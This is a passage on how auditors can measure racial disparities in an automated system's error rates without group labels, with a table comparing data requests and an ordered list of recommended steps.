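Andrus and Villeneuve note that in many sectors the law forbids companies only from asking people their race. Companies may still use race to test for discrimination, so they infer it from names and addresses.

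In January 2025, President Trump revoked two executive orders, cited by Elzayn and colleagues, that had told federal agencies in 2021 and 2023 to measure disparities in their programmes. Legal pressure can still produce data. To settle a federal housing lawsuit, Meta agreed in 2022 to build a system for measuring racial disparities in its advertising, and it has since begun asking users to volunteer demographic information.

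### What to ask for first

| Extra data | Group B's error rate | Who has to reveal their group |
|---|---|---|
| District totals only | 4.2% to 22.5% | Nobody |
| One more neighbourhood | 5.0% to 22.5% | Nobody directly |
| Secure computation, 60% answer | 8.3% to 18.3% | 60,000 people, in masked form |
| 400 errors, 75% answer | 9.3% to 17.5% | 300 people |
| 400 errors, all answer | 12.5% to 15.0% | 400 people |
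| Inner cells with noise | 13.5% to 14.0% | Nobody new, if the operator has labels |

An auditor should start with the requests that give the most information for the least intrusion:

1. Ask whether the operator already holds group labels. If it does, request the inner cells, with noise if necessary.
2. If it doesn't, establish the composition of the decisions themselves, because every later calculation depends on it.
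3. Request a labelled random sample of errors from each district, and put the effort into getting answers from everyone in it.
4. If false positives and false negatives matter separately, or the operator finds errors only through complaints, ask for a random recheck of decisions and label those as well.
5. For a system that will run for years, propose secure computation with an independent label-holder.
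6. If the operator refuses to let anyone label people, ask for separate totals for the places where nearly everyone belongs to one group.
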